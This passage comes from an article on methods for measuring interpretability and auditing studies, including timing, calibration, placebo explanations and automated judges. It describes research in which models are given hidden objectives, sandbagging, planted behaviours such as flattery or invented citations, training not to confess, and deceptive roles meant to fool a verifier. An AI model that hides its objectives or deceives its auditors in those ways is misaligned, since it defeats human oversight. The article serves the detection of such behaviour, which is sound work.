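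An audit that ends without success has a *censored time*, which shows only that success would have taken longer. Leaving it out makes audits look too quick, and so does treating it as a success. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they often use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It starts with 100% of audits unsolved and updates this share whenever someone succeeds:

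new share unsolved = old share × (1 − successes at that time ÷ auditors still working just before it)

For the serial hours in Anthropic's game, the calculation is:

| Serial hours | Teams still working | Calculation | Share unsolved | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 100% × 3/4 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 3 | 75% × 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 2 | 50% × 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| 14 or more | 1 | no success | 25% | 75% |

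The median is 6 hours, the time by which half the teams had succeeded. Nobody can calculate the ordinary mean, because the fourth team's time is unknown, but we can calculate the mean time spent up to a 14-hour limit. This is the length of each period multiplied by the share of audits still unsolved during it:

(1.5 × 100%) + (4.5 × 75%) + (5 × 50%) + (3 × 25%) = 8.125 hours

The three successful teams alone averaged 6.2 hours.

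These figures only illustrate the method, because the four teams had different access, so they do not share a single F(t). Even with identical access, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of three out of four would run from about 19% to 99%.

The method also assumes that people who stop would have done as well from then on as those who continued. If the fourth team had stopped after 4 hours, the estimate would have reached 100% at 11 hours, because both remaining teams succeeded. The assumption is reasonable if the team stopped because its booked time ran out, but not if it stopped because it was stuck.

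If a wrong account ends an audit, the auditor should stay in the calculation, counted as unsuccessful, until the time limit. Suppose four auditors have up to ten hours each. Two give correct accounts, after 2 and 6 hours, one gives a wrong account after 4 hours, and one is still working at the limit. This method gives an F(10) of 50%, which is correct because half the auditors were right. Treating the wrong account as a censored time instead gives 62.5%.

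### Hours, queries, money and mental effort

Time is only one cost of an audit, and there is more than one way to count it.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Serial hours | time during which at least one person was working | how many people were working |
| Researcher-hours | everyone's working time added together | how long the developer waited |
| Queries | prompts or experiments run on the model | thinking time, and how much each query revealed |
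| Computing cost | processor time or money | human work |
| Reported mental effort | how demanding people found the task | effort they did not notice or remember |

A developer waiting to release a model cares most about serial hours, while one with few skilled auditors cares more about researcher-hours. In Anthropic's game, the slowest successful team took about seven times as many serial hours as the fastest, and the gap in researcher-hours was much larger. Query counts are hard to compare between tools. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, an AI auditor that could see traces of the fine-tuning did better with five prompts than another did with fifty.

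People may also find a task easier without finishing it sooner. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of an AI agent trying to make coffee in a simple game. The agent failed or struggled because the researchers had changed its surroundings, for instance by moving an object it needed. Participants chose what had gone wrong from 16 combinations of object and event. Some also saw generated images of what the agent had expected its surroundings to look like.

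The images raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 65%, but average time per case barely changed, from 3.68 to 3.55 minutes. If Singh and colleagues had recorded only time, the images would have seemed useless. Dividing time by accuracy shows the benefit, because the time spent per correct answer fell from about 14 minutes to 5.5. The recorded time also included watching the video and writing down reasons, and an explanation could do little to shorten either.

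After all four cases, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six ratings of demands such as mental effort and frustration. Those who had seen the images reported a lower load. Because participants answered only once, the ratings can't show which cases were hard.

Another approach is to measure how much evidence people need before they will answer. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, gradually revealed photographs of faces to 62 people, starting with the pixels that an explanation method rated most important. Participants could say the face was angry, happy, or that they didn't know. With 6% of the pixels visible, they named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 cases, and with 60% visible they always did. When little of the picture was visible, people were almost twice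 as likely to name an emotion with the best of the three methods as with the worst. Scores calculated without people did not rank the methods consistently.

### Speed and accuracy in one number

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so a difference in speed is hard to interpret when accuracy also differs. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine the two in an *information transfer rate*:

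information transfer rate = I(person's answers; model's answers) ÷ average response time

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much a person's answer reveals about the model's. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time. Someone who always matches the model provides 1 bit per answer, and someone who guesses provides none. If people are equally accurate whether the model answers "yes" or "no", 90% agreement provides 0.53 bits per answer and 80% provides 0.28. A person who takes ten seconds per answer to reach 90% agreement scores 0.053 bits per second. One who takes five seconds to reach 80% scores slightly higher, at 0.056, despite making twice as many mistakes.

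Schmidt and Biessmann asked online workers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw the plain text, while others saw it with three words highlighted to explain a model's prediction. The words were chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method based on which words tend to occur with each prediction.

| Bits per second | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
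|---|---|---|---|
| Book descriptions | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Film reviews | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

On film reviews, COVAR raised workers' accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% and cut their average time from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. Each COVAR explanation also took only 0.014 seconds to compute, compared with 0.75 seconds for LIME.

However, the workers never saw the model's answers and were asked to choose the correct label, not to predict the model, so the rate may show how strongly the highlights steered them towards the model's answer, whether or not they understood it. Schmidt and Biessmann checked for this by dividing the rate for the model's answers by the rate for the correct labels. With COVAR on film reviews, the ratio was about 1.2, which they interpret as a sign that people trusted the model too much. The measure is also hard to apply to a full audit, because a written causal account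 is not a choice from a fixed list and has no obvious value in bits.

A study of programmers used a different formula. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, asked 63 students and professional developers to read pieces of Java code and answer three questions about each one they said they understood. One of the study's scores was

score = share of questions answered correctly × (1 − time taken ÷ longest time for that piece of code)

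This formula gives the slowest reader a zero even if all three answers are correct, the same score as someone who gave up. To combine accuracy and time in any single score, researchers have to choose how many seconds a mistake counts for. They can avoid that choice by using F(t), which shows how many people have met a set standard for a correct account by each time.

### Answers within 45 seconds

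When a job has a deadline, the most relevant figure is F(t) at that deadline. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a language model's solution to a school maths problem was correct. They call a solution "legible" if it is clear and easy to check. They point out that people may be able to check a solution without knowing how the model reached it, so the experiment measures something narrower than the legibility of a model.

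Training a model only to get the right answer made people slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the large model to write solutions that a much smaller model would accept. In a helpful role, they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in a deceptive role, for wrong ones that it accepted. Between rounds, they retrained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions written in the helpful role. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, though a model trained only for correctness still solved more problems.

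The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the times. The reported times are averages over correct judgements only, and some of those judgements were lucky guesses, because the instructions told people to guess if time was running out.

The choice of time limit can also decide which tool looks better. Suppose tool A helps 40% of auditors succeed within one hour and 50% within ten hours, while tool B helps 10% succeed within one hour and 80% within ten. Tool A would look better in a one-hour test, but tool B would look better in a ten-hour test. Researchers should therefore base the limit on how long real auditors will have, or run the longer test and report how the success rate changes over time.

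### What distorts the clock

People get faster with practice. In a pilot for the 45-second experiment, ten people spent a month judging solutions in the order of the training rounds that produced them. Any change between rounds could have come from the solutions, from practice or from tiredness, and Kirchner and colleagues consider the pilot potentially flawed. For the main experiment, they assigned solutions at random to 75 people, each of whom worked for at most four hours.

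People still learn as they go when tasks come in random order, but the effect of that learning is spread evenly over the things being compared. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) gave 44 students eight pieces of Java code in random order. The students got faster during the session and were no less accurate. In a fixed order, the last pieces would have seemed easier than they were.

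Differences in skill can be even larger than differences between tasks. In Scalabrino and colleagues' study, times typically varied by about 185 seconds between people reading the same code and by about 162 seconds between pieces of code read by the same person. Three-quarters of the times were no longer than 164 seconds, but the longest was 1,649 seconds. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reused this dataset but left out the times, partly because they varied so much.

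Researchers can deal with skill and practice together by having each auditor work on several models, in different orders. In this invented example, model A takes two hours longer to explain than model B, one auditor is always four hours slower than the other, and both are two hours faster on their second audit:

| Auditor | First audit | Second audit | Extra time for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | A, 8 hours | B, 4 hours | 4 hours |
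| Slower | B, 10 hours | A, 10 hours | 0 hours |

The average difference is two hours, which is correct. If the faster auditor had worked only on A and the slower one only on B, A would have seemed easier. If both had started with A, A would have seemed four hours harder. The two models also need different planted behaviours, because an auditor who has found a behaviour once will recognise it the next time. The researchers then have to swap the behaviours between the models for different auditors, or they will not know whether the model or the behaviour made an audit slow.

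Real data are less tidy, so researchers can use a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method that estimates these influences together:

log(time) = average + tool + order + auditor + model + remaining variation

The method treats the auditors and models in the experiment as samples from larger groups, so the margin of error accounts for how results would differ with other people and models. Otherwise, twenty audits of one model might count as twenty independent pieces of evidence about models of that kind. The logarithm keeps a few very long audits from dominating the result. Censored times require a version of the method designed for survival data, since an ordinary regression would treat "14 or more" as exactly 14.

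Statistical methods cannot correct for timing that started or stopped at the wrong point. Anthropic did not count the time spent training the sparse autoencoders. If a tool takes 200 hours to prepare and saves five hours per audit, it takes 40 audits to recover the preparation time. Researchers should therefore report preparation time separately, along with how many audits can share it.

People who give up also complicate the measurement of time. In about 31% of Scalabrino and colleagues' evaluations, people said they could not understand the code, and the study's main time measure excludes these cases. A better procedure would record when people give up and count their tasks as unsolved until the time limit. Paying people for the full period, whether or not they succeed, would also give them less reason to leave early.

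It is also hard to say when an auditor has found the cause. Anthropic stopped timing at the key discovery, before the teams had written their accounts. In Scalabrino and colleagues' study, people ended the timing themselves by saying that they understood. In about a fifth of the evaluations, they said they understood but then answered at most one of the three questions correctly.

One way to measure finishing time is to have auditors submit dated accounts as they work, which graders mark only after the audit. The finishing time is then the date of the first correct account that the auditor did not later abandon. Auditors should not learn their marks during the audit, or they could keep guessing until one account passed.

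### Experience from studies of computer code

Software engineers have faced these problems for decades, because much of their work is understanding code that other people wrote. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, 2022) reviewed 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019, with a median of 34 participants. Many did not use well-known remedies. Of the 69 experiments in which every participant tried every condition, 45 varied the order of tasks. Only 6 of the 25 that compared separate groups balanced them by skill or experience.

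This research also shows that it matters which task is timed. Arvan and colleagues had five experienced software engineers rank the eight pieces of code by difficulty and compared the ranking with 14 measures taken from the students. The time students needed to work out a program's output matched the ranking best, with a correlation of 0.86, which means the two orders agreed on about 26 of the 28 possible pairs. The time students spent reading the code had a correlation of 0.50. Their accuracy on questions about the code's form, such as whether a name appeared in a condition, had a correlation of −0.37, though with only eight pieces of code this could be chance. The ranking was expert opinion, so the experiment shows which measures agree with experienced engineers but can't establish which are right.

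Timing people takes a lot of work, and software engineers have long hoped to replace it by calculating difficulty from the code, for example by counting lines, branches or nested loops. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, mostly of this kind, on 444 evaluations of 50 pieces of code. None correlated more than weakly with how well people understood the code or how long they took. Combining the measures improved predictions of correctness somewhat, but hardly improved predictions of time. The predicted times were off by about two minutes on average, and the average time was only 143 seconds.

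Later work is only slightly more encouraging. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) cites a reanalysis of Scalabrino and colleagues' earlier data that found small but statistically significant correlations. *Cognitive complexity* is a newer formula intended to reflect how hard code is for people to follow. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), a 2020 study found that it was related to how long people took and to their own ratings, but less to whether they were right. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) concludes that such formulas are at best weakly related to what people do.

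Slack and colleagues' count of operations was a better guide to time, since people took longer as the count rose. But their participants were carrying out a model's calculations step by step, so more operations meant more work. Programmers can skip familiar code and may get stuck on a single unfamiliar command. Auditors of a large network also choose what to examine, so the number of its parts may be an equally poor guide to how long they need.

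## Do people notice when their explanation is wrong?

Auditors usually stop looking once they believe they have found the cause, so those who are confident in a wrong explanation stop too early. Programmers in Scalabrino and colleagues' study often said they understood a piece of code and then failed the questions about it. Seeing how a model works can make its errors harder to notice, as in the experiments on apartment prices. Testers therefore need to know how well people can judge their own explanations.

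### Guessing what a game-playing agent wants

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent gained points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. An answer was correct if it matched the reward used to train the agent.

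The 100 online participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. They stated their confidence after every answer and later rated how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
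| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants did clearly better than chance (25%) for every goal only with the videos. With the reward forecasts, they identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life about half the time, because its rewards were the only negative ones, but they were close to chance on the other three agents. With the maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

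Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. They got 38% of these right, compared with 31% of the rest, and the difference comes almost entirely from the videos. With the other three explanations, they were right about as often when confident (29%) as when not (28%).

Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of understanding. Descriptions of the next action seemed almost as helpful as the videos, but people who read them did little better than chance. The reward forecasts ranked second for accuracy but last for rated understanding.

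Response times didn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones either. For three of the explanations, both took about equally long. Right answers took longer with descriptions of the next action (p = 0.029), but one such result in four tests is weak evidence. People who spent more time overall were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325), and time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

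Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Clearer instructions might have raised accuracy. But confusion would not explain why participants were so often confident, since confused people have good reason to be unsure.

### Scoring confidence

A person is well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. To measure this, testers can ask auditors for the probability that their account is correct and calculate a *Brier score*:

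Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the account is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. For an auditor who is 90% sure of two accounts, one right and one wrong, the two terms are:

right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The score is the average, 0.41, and lower is better. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Auditors get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an account has a 60% chance of being right, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying 90% gives 0.33.

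The Ms. Pacman participants chose words, not probabilities, so we can't calculate their exact Brier scores. If "confident" and "very confident" both meant 75% sure, the confident answers they gave without the videos would score about 0.42 (lower is better). If they had admitted to guessing and said 25% each time, the same answers would have scored 0.21.

Testers should report accuracy alongside the Brier score, because an auditor could submit a nonsense explanation, give it a 0% chance of being right and get a perfect Brier score.

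### Placebo explanations

A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no useful information about the model. Researchers can compare people who get a placebo with people who get nothing, to measure the effect of simply having something to read, and with people who get a real explanation, to measure the effect of its content. The Ms. Pacman study had no placebo group and no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the misplaced confidence or people would have been just as confident without them.

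*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used all three groups, with 63 people in each. Participants learned to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each practice decision they saw the best age, and two groups also got a message from an AI agent. In a real explanation, the agent might say that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments, whereas in a placebo it might say only that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits.

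In a later test without help, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanations. Real explanations clearly beat placebos, but their advantage over no explanation was less certain because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned and not for the size of their errors. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or placebos, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

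*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used placebos to test explanations of models that predict Airbnb prices. Each of 796 online participants compared two models ten times, each time choosing the one they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The correct answer was the New York model, which did better when both were tested on New York listings.

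Participants saw bar charts of how much weight each model gave to features such as the number of bedrooms. For ridge and lasso, two simple models that add up weighted features, the bars showed the model's own weights. SHAP, a method for explaining other models, estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The placebo charts looked the same but had random weights. Some participants saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with eight more.

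| Correct choices (difference from placebo, in points) | 19 features | Eight additional features |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% (+5.6) | 46.7% (−13.5) |
| Lasso | 54.1% (+4.6) | 54.3% (−5.9) |
| SHAP | 52.6% (+3.1) | 69.5% (+9.3) |

With the larger set of features, SHAP was almost 20 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than the placebo. The placebo's random charts contained no information about which model was better, so its 60.2% score must have come from something else. The screen also showed each model's error on the current listing. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in six of the ten comparisons with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller one, very close to the placebo scores. Dinu and colleagues suggest that this explains the placebo scores, but they did not test it.

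The comparison between explanations is less reliable, because each kind of explanation was shown with a different pair of models. With the larger set of features, the two SHAP models had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46, so SHAP users may have had an easier choice. With 19 features, the two ridge models' scores differed by less than 0.01, so neither model was much better than the other.

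Explanations may also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high school graduates an AI model's answers to difficult exam problems, half of them wrong. The paper's reported rates imply that people accepted 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an explanation supporting it, and 47% when they saw arguments against it as well. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, asking auditors to write down the best case against their own account would take little effort.

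AI judges may have a similar weakness. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that language models became more confident but no more accurate when they had an explanation to read. The increase in confidence apparently didn't depend on what the explanation contained.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Circuits are hard to read even for specialists, so some researchers have tried to simplify them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool that analyses OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion learned values. One page shows which input words influenced the output, another compares the prompt with known kinds of task, and a third draws a circuit. A second AI model explains each chart in words. Eighteen computer science students, most with little or moderate experience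 of language models, used the tool for about an hour.

The students preferred the circuit and task pages to the page on input words. They gave a three-dimensional plot of tasks a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity, and the chart of input words a median of 3 for ease of use. In interviews, they praised charts they could explore, but many found the main circuit graph overwhelming.

To measure understanding, Eidt and Feldhus asked three multiple-choice questions about each page. Beginners averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. They conclude that the tool made the analyses easier for inexperienced people to understand, but nobody answered the questions without the AI explanations, so the questions may simply have been easy. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context. Because almost every answer was correct, we can't tell from the scores whether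 people understood the pages they liked any better than the pages they disliked.

Experience had a correlation of 0.30 with the scores, which was not statistically significant. But with 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual threshold, so experience could still matter.

The study also did not test whether students could spot a wrong explanation. An automatic check failed to confirm about 11% of the AI model's claims on the page about input words and 4% on the circuit page. The tool displays these results, but they don't measure whether people notice errors themselves.

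### The interpretability illusion

People can also be misled when they look for patterns themselves. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied units in BERT, an early transformer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they included characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have given the unit a clear but misleading description.

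The examples that activate a unit most strongly change with the text that researchers happen to use. This is separate from the earlier problem that units respond to other things when they are less active.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how often they would see patterns where there might be none. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a unit, some contained those that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the units), and others contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they weren't evidence that a unit was a more meaningful part of the network than an arbitrary mixture.

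This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar patterns of activity, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies a different region of BERT's representation space, so the theme changes from one collection to the next. A simple precaution is to write the description using one collection and test it on another.

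### What an untrained network can look like

Features from sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the learned values of language models with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity. A language model described each feature from examples, and the score measured how well the description predicted which words would activate the feature. In many cases, especially with larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained ones.

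The descriptions may have been correct. Many features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words, and a network can distinguish words without having learned anything. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The score did not capture that difference. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something of value in trained models, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing.

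*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Researchers can also randomise one part of a network at a time, or use a partly trained version, to find where and when a result appears.

Researchers could test people by mixing features from trained and untrained networks and counting how often auditors claim that a feature from an untrained network has learned a concept. The equivalent for a full audit is a model with nothing planted in it, like the harmless models in the sandbagging game. An auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model will succeed whenever there is one, so researchers can only measure false alarms on models that have none.

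### Are trained auditors harder to fool?

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who could only look at what the researchers showed them, whereas trained auditors can test their ideas. An auditor who thinks Llama cannot compare decimals can change the page layout and see the error disappear. The Ms. Pacman participants could not move a ghost to see what the agent would do. This difference is a serious objection to applying the experiments' results to professional audits.

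There is some evidence that expertise helps. Three of Anthropic's four teams found the planted objective, although the professional auditors in the sandbagging game were misled. In a small experiment on loan decisions, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that explanations swayed novices most, while experts' trust better matched the quality of the AI system. However, that study measured trust, not whether participants could explain the system correctly.

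Even experts can fail to notice that an explanation is wrong. The annotators who saw patterns in random directions of BERT were the researchers themselves. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially widely used ones.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether practitioners could tell that a model relied on an irrelevant signal in its training data. The researchers randomly chose which practitioners to tell about possible signals of this kind. None of the explanation methods was effective for practitioners who were not told. Auditors still have to think of the right idea themselves, even when an experiment can refute a wrong one.

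Experiments can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random starting points. In one test, they edited a language model's features for Paris so that the model would place the city in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on such edits and the ordinary ones 0.72. A successful edit shows that changing those features changes the answer, but not that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

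Experiments therefore need controls as much as explanations do. The ELIA study included one, and found that switching off the features and paths in a traced circuit changed the model's output much more than switching off random ones. This doesn't show whether running such experiments makes auditors better judges of their own explanations. To test that, researchers could ask skilled auditors for the probability that their explanation is correct, before and after they experiment, and compare the Brier scores, which none of these studies did.

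## Can automated judges and auditors stand in for people?

A human auditor can investigate a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as a reason for using AI agents instead, and adds that human auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. An AI agent can start the same audit from scratch as often as researchers like.

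Researchers have built automated judges, which score existing explanations, and automated auditors, which investigate a model and produce explanations. An automated judge is a good substitute for people if it gives the scores they would give. A good substitute for a human auditor is harder to define, because an automated auditor might fail where a person would succeed, or find the right cause in a way that no person could.

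### Scoring labels for units and features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of automated judging that later work followed. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and wrote a short label saying what the unit responds to. A second AI model, the simulator, used only the label to predict the unit's activity on each token of other text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

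OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 units, far more than people could have tested. Only about one in 300 scored 0.8 or higher, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. As in tests on people, a low score may come from a poor label instead of a confusing unit. Here it may also come from the simulator misapplying a good label. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that the simulators did not match human performance either. It also reports that people preferred the labels with higher scores, which is some evidence that the labels made sense to people and not only to the two AI models.

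A label can score well and still be wrong. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears ten times in a 1,000-word text and the feature is equally active on four. A simulator given the label "the word stop" would predict activity on all ten and get a correlation of 0.63, even though six of those predictions were wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked GPT-4's labels more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied.

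Predicting activity token by token is expensive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later system cut the cost about 150-fold by using open-source models and asking only which whole passages activate a feature. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a similar method with 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is only about 9 percentage points better.

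Some tests contain less obvious shortcuts. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on features of GPT-2. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages that did not activate the feature and 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the label and the text reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, when it was given the number of marks on the inactive passages. The AI judges reached 83.8%.

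The judges do not seem to have used this shortcut, since removing it left the scores of the one judge tested about the same. Even so, 83.8% is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best such rule. Swapping the labels between features is another useful check. In a test without these shortcuts, one judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when it saw the right label and 0.01 when it saw the wrong one, so it was using the labels.

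### How closely judges agree with people

In *C²R*, three people did the same task as an AI judge, predicting which text would activate a feature, and their answers matched the judge's 97.3% of the time. But the feature scores based on their answers had a correlation of only 0.74 with the judge's, so the judge's scores accounted for little more than half of the variation in people's. This can happen if most features score about the same, because a few disagreements can then change their order. High agreement on single answers therefore does not guarantee that a judge will rank features as people would.

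In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers compared their judgements with an automatic score. They rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. When the ratings and scores were reduced to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the score on 38 features and the other on 37. However, they rated how plausible the explanations were, not whether they were correct.

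The most thorough comparison concerns units in image networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants in the two-choice image task with a formula. It relies on DreamSim, a program whose developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. For each of the two test photographs, the formula calculates

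preference = average similarity to the strong reference images − average similarity to the weak ones

It then converts the difference between the photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = σ(α × (preference of the strong photograph − preference of the weak one))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. If the strong photograph has a preference of 0.30 and the weak one −0.05, the difference is positive, so the probability is above 50%. The constant α determines how far above. The researchers fitted only α to people's answers, using 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

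Across the units that people had judged, the formula's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so chance variation would have limited even a perfect formula to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the formula to pick untested units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be especially easy or hard, and showed them to 236 new participants. People did better than usual on the units chosen as easy and worse on those chosen as hard, and the correlation was 0.85. This is strong evidence because the researchers made the predictions before they collected the human answers.

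The formula rewards success by elimination, as does the two-choice task it imitates, because it uses similarity to the weak reference images. It can therefore replace people in that task, but a high score doesn't show that people could say what the unit responds to.

AI judges can also favour labels that suit AI readers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compared human and AI labels for eight groups of units in a circuit that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. An AI simulator used each label to predict which input words activated the group or which outputs the group made more likely. Human and AI labels did about equally well on inputs (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but the AI labels did better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The system wrote several candidate labels and kept the one with the best score, which may have given the AI labels an advantage. The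 comparison measured only how useful the labels were to an AI simulator, so people might still find the human ones more useful.

### An agent plays Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic built an AI agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It then gave the agent the auditing game that its human teams had played, in which the task was to find the model's hidden objective. The agent found it in 13% of attempts, whereas all three human teams with access to the training data had succeeded. Testing only the agent would have led researchers to badly underestimate what people could do.

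The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. More attempts alone could explain this gain, since four independent attempts that each succeed 13% of the time will include at least one success 43% of the time. It is still difficult to recognise which answer is right.

Single agents often fixated on an early idea. They also lost track of what they had done during long investigations, which Anthropic says a person would not do. Anthropic therefore warns against drawing confident conclusions about which tools would help people. It had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

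Two other agents did narrower jobs. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the worrying transcripts and decide what they meant.

### AuditBench

A single game can't show whether a tool helps in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

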